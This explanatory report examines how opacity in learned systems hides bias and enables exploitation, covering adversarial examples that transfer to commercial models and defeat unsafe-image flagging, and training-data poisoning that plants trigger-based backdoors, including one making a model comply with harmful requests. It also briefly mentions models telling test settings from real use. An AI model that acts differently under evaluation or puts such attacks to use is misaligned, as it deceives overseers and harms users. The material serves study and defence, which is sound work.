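# How opacity exposes machine-learning systems to exploitation and hides the sources of their bias

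## What opacity, exploitation and bias mean in a learned system

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use learned systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to sort job applications, and chatbots run on very large ones. The learned rule is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system behaves. A small system may have thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. No one chose the weights individually, and few people can look at them and explain why the system turned down one applicant and accepted another.

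A learned system is opaque when the people who need to know why it behaves as it does cannot find out. Opacity raises a security concern because someone may plant or exploit a flaw that nobody else can see. It also raises a concern about fairness, since the system may treat some people worse than others while those responsible for it cannot explain why.

### How a system learns

An engineer could write a program by hand to sort job applications. It might reject anyone with less than two years' experience, add points for a relevant degree, and pass everyone above ten points to a recruiter. Someone who reads the code can find the line that rejected a given applicant. If the line is unfair, the engineer can change it and know roughly what will happen.

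A learned version starts from examples. The employer gathers, say, 50,000 old applications, each labeled with whether a recruiter invited the person to interview. The builder then picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives cross-entropy as the common choice for classification tasks. For one example, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. If the recruiter invited the applicant and the model put the chance of "invite" at 90%, the loss is about 0.11. At 10%, the loss is about 2.3, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

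Training lowers the loss in small steps. The computer draws a batch of examples at random, calculates for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose (the slope), and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the old weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The computer updates every weight this way at once, then draws another batch and repeats the process for thousands or millions of rounds. Afterwards the builder tests the model on examples kept out of training, which measures how often the model's outputs match the labels but doesn't explain any single decision.

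A model's weights also depend partly on chance. A random seed, a number that the builder sets or the computer picks, determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different weights, and the resulting models can disagree about particular applicants even when their overall scores match.

Most current systems are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units; the weights are the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network that processes images, the first layers may learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, without anyone coding these features. So the hiring network has no line of code that rejected the applicant, and it may not even have a part that corresponds to "experience". According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue,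 and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a developer may not know which elements of a finished program come from direct human choices, which follow logically from those choices, and which the system learned from statistical patterns in the data.

Language models go through this process in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into a product, for instance by rewarding answers that people or other models judge to be good. Some of these judges are specialists. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that start-ups contract lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade the answers of AI models.

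The training stages use very different amounts of data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model whose training data is also published. Its pre-training stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and its "midtraining" stage 100 billion, with a further extension to help the model handle long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for post-training, less than a hundredth of the pre-training figure. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. The size of a dataset therefore doesn't reliably indicate its influence, and anyone looking for the origin of a behaviour has to consider all the stages.

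### Burrell's three forms of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three kinds of algorithmic opacity that people tend to treat as one. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or a state withholds how the system works. The second is what she called technical illiteracy, the gap between people who can read code and people who cannot. The third comes from machine learning itself, which computes at a scale and in a form that do not match human reasoning. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that Burrell thought people must tell these kinds apart to match each with a measure that could prevent harm.

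Suppose, for example, that a vendor trains the hiring model and sells it to an employer, and a rejected applicant wants to know why they were rejected. The vendor treats the model as a trade secret, so at first the applicant and the employer can see only the score.

Suppose a court now orders the vendor to publish everything, including the weights and code. The applicant can download the files, which contain several gigabytes of numbers, but neither the applicant nor the employer's personnel manager has the training to use them. The applicant hires a machine-learning engineer, who can run the model, confirm that it gives the same score, and test whether changing the application changes the score. But when she looks inside the model for the reason, she finds millions of weights, most of which contribute a little to every decision, and no short explanation in human terms of what they do together.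 This mismatch of scale remains after the files are public and an expert has examined them.

A simple system can also be opaque if its owner keeps it secret. If the vendor replaced the network with a twelve-line scorecard that any clerk could follow, but kept the scorecard secret, the applicant would know as little as before.

Opacity therefore depends on both the system and the person trying to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* builds on Burrell and distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because a particular user lacks the means to understand them, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human, whether developer or user, can understand them. The paper also objects to calling every practical limit "illiteracy". That objection seems right, since the engineer in the example is literate but may lack the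 several years she would need to study the network.

Burrell's list, now a decade old, probably needs an addition, because all its forms of opacity concern an algorithm that does not change its behavior in response to being examined. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds, among others, an adversarial form, in which the system under oversight behaves strategically. This has some basis in observation, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. An ordinary applicant-sorting network does nothing like this, but a large language model doing the same job might.

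### Access, and who counts as an insider

Having access to a system is different from understanding it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the usual levels of access. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal computations, which also lets the person retrain the model experimentally. Grey-box access covers the range between the two, where the person sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer.

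Authors disagree about whether white-box access includes the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts knowledge of the training data as part of a white-box attack, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) likewise puts the data and the training pipeline under white-box access. Casper and colleagues class data, documentation and source code separately, as "outside-the-box" access. Their division is more useful for questions about bias, because a person can have all of a model's weights without knowing what text or records it learned from. In this report, "white-box" therefore means access to weights and internal computations only.

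People outside the developing company mostly get black-box access, the lowest level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers often restrict external evaluators to it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. More access removes secrecy and lets a skilled person run tests that would otherwise be impossible, but it does not by itself make the weights intelligible.

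Exploitation means deliberately using or creating a flaw in a system for a purpose that its users, or those it affects, have not accepted. It is internal if the person responsible has an authorised role in training, supplying or running the system, as a developer, supplier, operator or employee does, and external otherwise.

Whether someone is an insider or an outsider does not determine whether they have white-box or black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* defines its levels by what an investigator can obtain, regardless of their institution, and the same logic applies to attackers. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them and have white-box access without any official role. A recruiter who uses the vendor's hiring service every day has an authorised role but sees only scores.

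NIST also distinguishes what attackers know from what they can control. They may control some of the training data, the labels, the model's weights, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code, including the random number generator. An attacker can control a small part of the training data while knowing nothing about the model that will be trained on it.

A contractor who labels data is hard to classify as internal or external. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts as an insider anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, and gives contractors as an example. The same page also lists contractors and vendors under "third-party threats", as people who are not formal members of the organisation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which concerns AI developers in particular, includes contractors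 with privileged access alongside employees among the people who might maliciously modify a model. A labeller usually has no such access and may never see the model, but the employer has authorised them to write part of what the model will learn, which gives them a role in training. Deliberate mislabelling by a contractor is therefore internal exploitation. Someone who posts misleading text on a public website remains external, even if a developer later collects that text for training.

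Labellers' motives can also make labels unreliable. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, paid workers on an online labour platform to mark posts as for Brexit, against it or neither, with eight workers to each post. In the first two batches of 1,000 posts, agreement between workers was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected 0.7975. Inspection showed that several of the most prolific workers were labelling without reading, either at random or by a fixed pattern, to get through more posts. These workers had passed the platform's filters, which required an approval rate of at least 98% over at least 1,000 tasks. The researchers caught them by comparing each worker with the majority of the other seven, and discarded the labels of anyone who agreed with that majority less than a quarter of the time.

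The definition covers these workers because they deliberately used a weakness in the labelling process for an end that the researchers had not accepted, although nothing suggests that they cared what any model would learn. It excludes a tired worker who makes honest mistakes. CISA's notion is broader because it includes negligence and accident, but also narrower because it concerns harm to the organisation. A vendor that secretly tunes the hiring model to favour its own paying customers is also committing internal exploitation, even though this harms applicants and enriches the organisation.

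### Bias and two ways to measure it

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups, persons or viewpoints, one that recurs across cases. Such a difference may or may not be unjust, and deciding which requires a further argument about what the system is for. Statistical bias, the gap between an estimator's average and the true value, is an unrelated concept. Finding a bias does not reveal its source, which is a factor in how the system is made or used that would change the bias if someone changed it.

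Two simple measures of bias apply to a system that makes yes-or-no decisions. The first is the difference between two groups' selection rates, where a group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects. The second is the difference between their error rates, where a group's error rate is the share of its members about whom the system decides wrongly. The two measures can give completely different results, as an example with ten imaginary applicants shows.

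| Applicant | Group | Able to do the job | Model's decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | select | no |
| 2 | A | yes | select | no |
| 3 | A | no | reject | no |
| 4 | A | no | reject | no |
| 5 | A | no | reject | no |
| 6 | B | yes | select | no |
| 7 | B | yes | reject | yes |
| 8 | B | no | select | yes |
| 9 | B | no | reject | no |
| 10 | B | no | reject | no |

The model selects two of the five applicants in each group, so both selection rates are 40% and the difference is zero. It makes no errors in group A and two in group B, so the error rates are 0% and 40%, a difference of 40 percentage points. Someone who checked only selection rates would find nothing wrong. Applicant 7, an able candidate who lost a place while the model selected an unable one from the same group, might see it differently. (With five people in a group, one changed decision moves a rate by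 20 points, so a real test needs far larger numbers before anyone can call a difference systematic.)

A model can also have equal error rates but unequal selection rates. Suppose that three of the five applicants in group A and one of the five in group B can do the job, and that the model never makes a mistake. Its error rate is zero for both groups, but it selects 60% of group A and 20% of group B. A model without errors selects exactly the applicants who can do the job, so its selection rates will differ whenever the groups' shares of able applicants differ. Deciding whether the gap in error rates or the gap in selection rates should be zero takes a judgement about what equal treatment requires, which arithmetic cannot provide.

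Even the error rate can hide a difference between groups, because it counts wrongful rejections and wrongful selections together. A model that wrongly selects one person in group A and wrongly rejects one in group B has an error rate of 20% in each, but only the person in group B has lost an opportunity. Analysts therefore often compare the share of able applicants whom the model rejects in each group. In the table, the model rejects neither of the two able applicants in group A and one of the two in group B.

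The measures also require different evidence. To compute selection rates, an auditor needs only the decisions and each person's group. That makes selection rates practical for checks such as the bias audits of automated hiring tools that New York City requires, which Casper and colleagues mention. Error rates require the third column of the table, which is mostly blank in practice because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. The usual substitute is past recruiters' decisions, but then an "error" is only a disagreement with the recruiters, and a model that exactly copied a prejudiced recruiter would have no errors in either group.

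### The questions that follow

These definitions leave three questions open. Does opacity make learned systems easier to exploit, for outsiders and for the people who build, supply or run them? When a system shows a bias, why is it so hard to tell which data or part of the model caused it? And what can an audit (an examination against a stated standard by someone accountable for the finding) establish about exploitability or the source of a bias, given how much of the system the auditor can see?

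## Whether opacity makes a system easier to exploit

The argument that opacity makes a learned system easier to exploit runs as follows:

1. Learned systems commonly contain flaws that someone could exploit.
2. Attackers can find many of these flaws without reading the weights.
3. Defenders need to inspect a system to find and repair its flaws.
4. Opacity therefore costs defenders more than it costs attackers.

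Most of the evidence about attackers comes from one well-studied flaw, the adversarial example. The claim about defenders is weaker than it looks, and the conclusion depends a good deal on the kind of opacity.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. If the input is a photograph, a person may see no difference between the altered version and the original. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) traces the discovery of adversarial examples to papers from 2013 and 2014, so researchers have had more than a decade to fix the problem.

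Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect. Suppose a simple model adds up a contribution from each of an image's 10,000 pixels and classifies the image as a stop sign if the total is above zero. A photograph scores 1.5. Changing one pixel by an invisible amount moves the total by only 0.0002, but 10,000 such changes that all lower the total move it by 2, to −0.5, and the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the total by about 0.02, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to very small changes in roughly the same way.

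Ordinary testing doesn't catch this because a test score estimates the average error over inputs that are likely to occur, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues point out in *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016). A model can score very well and still be wrong about the unlikely inputs that an attacker will look for.

To pick the harmful direction for each pixel, an attacker would seem to need the weights. Often another model's weights will do.

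### Why an attack on one model works on another

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) collects the early findings of transfer between networks trained on different data, between different architectures, and even between neural networks and other methods such as decision trees.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why attacks on a model's inputs can transfer to other models more easily than attacks on its internals. Models trained on similar data for similar purposes end up with similar input-output behaviour, even when their internals are very different. If two networks compute exactly the same function, any altered input that fools one must fool the other. But a harmful change to one network's internal representation need not have the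 same effect when applied to the other's. In the paper's simplified case, where the second representation is a random rotation of the first, the average size of the effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of internal dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions that is a little over 1%, and the effect is as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

The researchers tested whether attacks transfer between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Alterations to the raw image worked about as well on unseen classifiers as on the ones used to design them, while alterations to the internal layers mostly failed on unseen classifiers. Hiding a model's weights hides its internal layers, but transfer depends on input-output behaviour, much of which the model shares with any other model trained on similar data.

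Until recently it was less clear how far this held for large commercial systems. Gupta and colleagues describe two studies from 2024 in which images that got one vision-language model to produce forbidden content failed to do so on others. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images using three public image models, without querying the target models while doing so. On ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the altered image led the model to describe a different picture chosen by the researchers 77.1% of the time on average. An earlier method using the same three public models succeeded 36.2% of the time.

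The 77.1% figure calls for some caution because the researchers counted a success when a language model scored the similarity of two descriptions above 0.5, so a partial match could count. They also let each colour value move by up to 16 steps out of 255. On six of the models, halving that limit cut the success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%. But the results were worse for defenders in a more practical test, in which models had to flag unsafe images. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe images in their original form but only 9.1% of the altered ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 65.7% and 1.0%. Having the models reason for longer did not reliably help.

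The 2024 failures and the 2026 success are less contradictory than they look, partly because making a model misdescribe a picture is a different goal from making it produce forbidden text. Gupta and colleagues also found that image attacks can transfer when two models' internal representations happen to align, and Nie and colleagues found similarities between the later layers of their public models and those of two open models. They could not inspect the commercial models, but the attack's success suggests that those share similarities too.

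So the claims about attackers hold up well for this kind of flaw, but they apply less to flaws known only to the person who planted them, such as backdoors.

### What defenders need to see

Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, requires access to a model's weights but not an understanding of them. The claim that defenders need inspection conflates the two. During training, the computer searches for the small change to an input that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. Both steps use slopes that the computer calculates from the weights, so no one has to know what any weight means.

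Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built a model around a vision component that had undergone this kind of training. Under strong attack, its accuracy in answering questions about images was 11.7% higher on average than with earlier defences. Full access makes such repairs possible but doesn't guarantee that they work. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to an ordinary model with a fragile vision component, its performance fell on both altered and unaltered images.

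A developer has this access however secret the model is to everyone else. Secrecy keeps out customers and independent researchers who might notice something the developer missed. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to study the consequences. In its model, researchers report flaws, criminals exploit them, and systems are either open (free to examine) or closed (costly to examine). Whoever finds a system's flaw first wins it, and the chance of being first depends on skill.

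Suppose a researcher and a criminal of equal skill can each examine one of two systems, one open and one closed. A flaw is worth 2 to the researcher and 10 to the criminal. Examining the closed system costs 4, and examining the open one costs nothing. The researcher would lose by examining the closed system, so she examines the open one. If the criminal does too, he finds the flaw first half the time, for an expected gain of 5. If he examines the closed system, he has no competitor and gains 10 − 4 = 6. So the criminal finds the flaw in the closed system, and the researcher finds the one in the open system.

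Park and Park prove that this pattern persists with many systems if enough people search for flaws, criminals tend to gain more from a flaw than researchers do, and at least a few researchers can examine open systems at no cost. The proof doesn't automatically extend to cases where everyone faces even a small cost, although Park and Park expect open systems to be safer there too.

That last condition fits large models rather badly, since running one takes expensive hardware and testing it takes time, though users sometimes stumble on flaws for free. Park and Park's model also assumes that reported flaws lead to repairs. Repairing a neural network may mean retraining it, which can fail and doesn't change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. The result therefore supports inviting scrutiny more than it supports publishing weights. Their notion of openness includes paying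 for reported flaws and promising not to sue researchers, and a company can do both while keeping its weights private.

### The case for secrecy

Even advocates of transparency accept that secrecy can help. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding a well-built system's design may make its flaws harder to find, because attackers must first work out how it operates, but they object to relying on this. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) is more favorable to secrecy. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker will find any attack that exists, but real attackers have limited logical and programming abilities, and a defender might be able to use those limits against them.

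The same seems true of learned systems. Papernot and colleagues call an insider who has the model a strictly stronger adversary than an outsider who only watches its traffic. Although most of Nie and colleagues' attempts succeeded, more than a fifth failed, which might deter an attacker who has only one try.

Explanations can also make a model easier to copy. Suppose a lender's model is a weighted sum, and with each decision the lender reports how much the score would change if each input rose slightly. Those slopes are the weights, so a single explanation reveals them all. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, a copy of a small network for recognising handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned slopes, whereas reaching it with labels alone took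 1,000 queries. In another, the system told people which similar application would have succeeded, and 1,000 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Someone with a good copy can study its internals and build attacks that may also work on the original.

Explanations can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If everyone in the data had a certain disease, for example, this would reveal the person's diagnosis. The amount of leakage varies widely. On one lending dataset in the review, an attack identified about 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. On two other datasets, several versions of the attack did little better than chance.

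Some of this leakage is avoidable. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work reported. Adding noise to the explanations, capping extreme values and masking parts of them cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Explanations by example are harder to make private. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some methods explain a decision by displaying the training records that most influenced it, which directly breaches the privacy of those records.

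The most familiar worry about disclosure, though, is that the people being scored, rather than hackers, will game the system. If a bank publishes its scoring rule, applicants can change whatever the rule measures, for instance by opening several credit cards, without becoming any more likely to repay. Publishing the rule could therefore make it less accurate.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Everything about the system can be public except the key, a short secret that users can replace when they suspect a leak. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle can therefore still rely on secrets, but only on ones that are small and easy to change.

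A learned model has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. Its weights are a poor candidate because there are so many of them, replacing them requires retraining, and many attacks work without them. Gradient masking is one way to hide information from attackers. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes it as making a model's gradients uninformative to them. But an attacker may be able to get useful gradients from a substitute model instead.

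*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to defences and tells researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. The system may still keep secret the new random numbers it draws for each input, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence closer to a cipher, with a secret key built in. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data but not the key.

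Malik and colleagues provide some evidence that randomness works as a defence. They applied random changes to images before an ordinary model processed them. Against attackers who had the weights but didn't know about these changes, the model's performance rose from near zero to about the level of specially trained models. This gives some support to secrecy, but the test was easier than one that met Kerckhoffs's standard, in which attackers would know that the system makes random changes but not which changes it picks each time.

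Kerckhoffs's principle applies to models as a rule for designing defences, but it is less convincing as an argument for publishing weights. Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers to stay secure even if an enemy captured them, which does not mean he wanted armies to disclose them. Current models would also be much less secure after such exposure than a good cipher is.

### Gaming and the price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) argue against secret scoring rules in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, starting from the fact that a firm can plan for gaming. Suppose people who start with a score of 50 or more are qualified, anyone can add up to 10 points by gaming, and the firm sets the bar at 60. If the bar is public, every qualified applicant can reach it and no unqualified one can.

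Now suppose the firm hides the bar and applicants guess, from what they hear, that it is 55.

| Starting score | Qualified | Bar of 60 is public | Bar is hidden, guess is 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | no | cannot reach 60: reject | cannot reach 60: reject |
| 50 to 54 | yes | rises to 60: accept | stops at 55: reject |
| 55 to 59 | yes | rises to 60: accept | stays put: reject |
| 60 or more | yes | stays put: accept | stays put: accept |

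A qualified applicant at 52 raises her score to 55, stops there, and loses a loan she could have had. If starting scores are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 99, the firm decides wrongly on 10% of applicants, all of them qualified. With a public bar, it would make no mistakes. A guess that is off by only 5 points causes errors across a 10-point range because it misleads everyone who needed to raise their score.

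Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the firm's error rate when applicants respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the firm's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess. In the example, the price is 10% − 0 = 10 percentage points. The paper proves that the price is positive whenever the guess changes the outcomes of a share of people more than twice the public rule's error rate. Secrecy can only correct decisions that the public rule got wrong, so the share of corrected decisions can't exceed that error rate. If more than twice that share of outcomes change, the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections.

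The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces the firm's errors. If the firm had mistakenly set the bar at 55 and made it public, unqualified people who start between 45 and 49 would get in. If the bar were secret and everyone guessed 60, those people would give up and qualified applicants would still get through, so secrecy would have corrected the firm's mistake by luck.

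The researchers simulated applicants' behaviour using 20,222 records from Prosper, a lending platform. The price of opacity was about 9% when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and still about 4% when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, secrecy caused the model to reject roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a public rule, and people with few connections on the platform had less chance of guessing the rule well. When applicants knew the rule, the gaming-resistant model did about as well as an ordinary model did when nobody gamed at all, so secrecy could have improved its results very little.

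This is strong evidence against one specific policy, building a rule to withstand informed gaming and then hiding it. But the "correct" answers were the platform's own risk scores, not actual repayments, and the applicants' responses were simulated. Ghalme and colleagues also show that a firm that could predict the applicants' guesses could learn a good hidden rule, although they think this is unrealistic. And a public bar of 60 makes qualified people who score between 50 and 59 spend effort on gaming to get what they already deserve.

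Later work has mostly qualified earlier findings without overturning them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, and finds that hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the firm's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weighting. At γ = 0.9 that factor is ten, but the bound is a worst-case guarantee, not a typical error rate.

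Other papers consider options between secrecy and full disclosure. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that a firm sometimes does best by revealing part of its rule, as when an employer tells candidates which topics the interview will cover. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the firm publishes a range of possible rules and privately chooses among them. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), the firm picks a rule at random, so even total transparency doesn't tell applicants which one they will face. The random choice resembles a cipher's key. However, two identical applicants may get different answers, which a rejected one could reasonably resent.

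### Which kinds of opacity the argument covers

Burrell's three forms of opacity are deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the mismatch between a network's computations and human reasoning. The argument that opacity makes a system easier to exploit is strongest for the mismatch. An attacker needs to find only one input that works, and can search for it on a substitute model without understanding the network. A defender who wants to rule out such inputs has to know how the network behaves on every input, which nobody can simply read off the weights. The mismatch gives the defender almost no protection in return. Adversarial training does show, however, that some repairs are possible without understanding the network.

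Attackers probably also benefit when the organisation using a model lacks the skill to understand it. An employer that buys a hiring model may have no one who can examine it, whereas people who try to break models choose that work and tend to be good at it.

The argument that opacity makes a system easier to exploit holds only partly for deliberate secrecy, and it depends on what the owner hides. A firm that hides the standard applicants must meet can hurt both them and itself. Hiding a model's weights keeps out researchers who would report flaws, but it also slows attackers, and the developer can still run every test that requires the weights.

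When the danger comes from how many people have the information, disclosing it only to auditors avoids this dilemma. In the machine-learning governance scheme described by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, a trusted arbitrator, such as a regulator, does the auditing. An auditor could hold the weights, detailed explanations and training records without teaching applicants to game the score or helping a competitor copy the model. Security researchers already limit disclosure similarly. According to Hall and colleagues, the accepted practice is to report a flaw privately and publish it after the maker has had time to fix it.

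But telling an auditor the cutoff doesn't help the applicant at 52, who needed to know it herself. The auditor also receives the same unreadable weights as the developer, probably with less time to study them, and is one more person who could leak them.

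## Exploitation from outside through poisoned training data

An adversarial example fools a trained model, while poisoning happens earlier, when someone places data in a training set to change what the model learns. An outsider can do this without access to the model, as long as they can get text or records into the material that developers collect.

### How outsiders reach a training set

Language models learn mostly from the public web, and many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each of its monthly releases holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). No one can read that much text, so developers rely on automatic filters.

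Developers also share software tools, ready-trained models and datasets, any of which an attacker could corrupt, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Corrupting one of them can affect every product built on it. Some shared datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images, so a later user may download something different from what the list's makers saw. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M (40,000 of its 400 million images), for about $60.

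Attackers can also poison training data through comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's website would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages and replaced them with their own text in the archived copies. The new text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of all pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

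The estimate may be too high, since some sites with comment sections block automated posting, and other developers' filters may be stricter. At the estimated rate, someone who tried to post comments on about 190,000 pages could expect 250 comments to reach the corpus.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Suppose a corpus contains a million sentences saying the capital of France is Paris, and someone adds 250 saying it is Lyon. A model that simply learned the proportions would give Lyon a probability of about 0.025%. With ten times as much clean text, the probability would fall to 0.0025%.

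Now suppose the 250 added sentences contain a made-up word that appears nowhere else, always followed by gibberish. However much clean text the developer adds, every example of that word in the corpus will still be followed by gibberish.

Training a neural network has a similar effect to storing a table of proportions, although the network contains no such table. At first the model gives the gibberish a low probability, so the loss is large and the weights move a lot. No clean example contains the made-up word, so none directly trains the model to predict something else after it. But clean examples can gradually erode the new association by changing weights it shares with other behaviour.

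An association like this is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger they know. People who train models can plant backdoors more directly, but an outsider has to plant them through the training data.

### The near-constant count

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. For instance, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough for three out of four attacks to persist measurably through post-training. If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the data, bigger datasets are safer because attackers have to poison more text.

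In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

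They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

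The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed number of 250 documents with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of the training data.

| Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
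| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3's pre-training) | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |

One determined person could write 250 documents, but planting 3.5 million would be a large operation. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays fixed, a bigger dataset gives no protection and probably makes the attacker's job easier, because it draws on more websites. However, the last row is an extrapolation, since Souly and colleagues tested nothing near that size.

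They did find the same pattern in other settings. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the attack worked.

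Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that simple pre-training backdoors can survive it. Their version of the gibberish attack persisted with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

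Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* They analyze how strong, and so how noticeable, a trigger must be to backdoor a very simple classifier when an attacker controls a share π of one class's training examples. If the model's internal features are fixed, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) as the share shrinks. If the model can learn a new feature, it builds a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times as strong instead of 100 times, and the model's accuracy on clean inputs barely changes.

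This helps explain why small shares of poisoned data are more dangerous than older theory implied. But it doesn't quite predict a constant number of poisoned examples, because a smaller share still requires a stronger trigger. The experiments used simulated data and small image datasets and did not test language models.

### When 250 documents are too few

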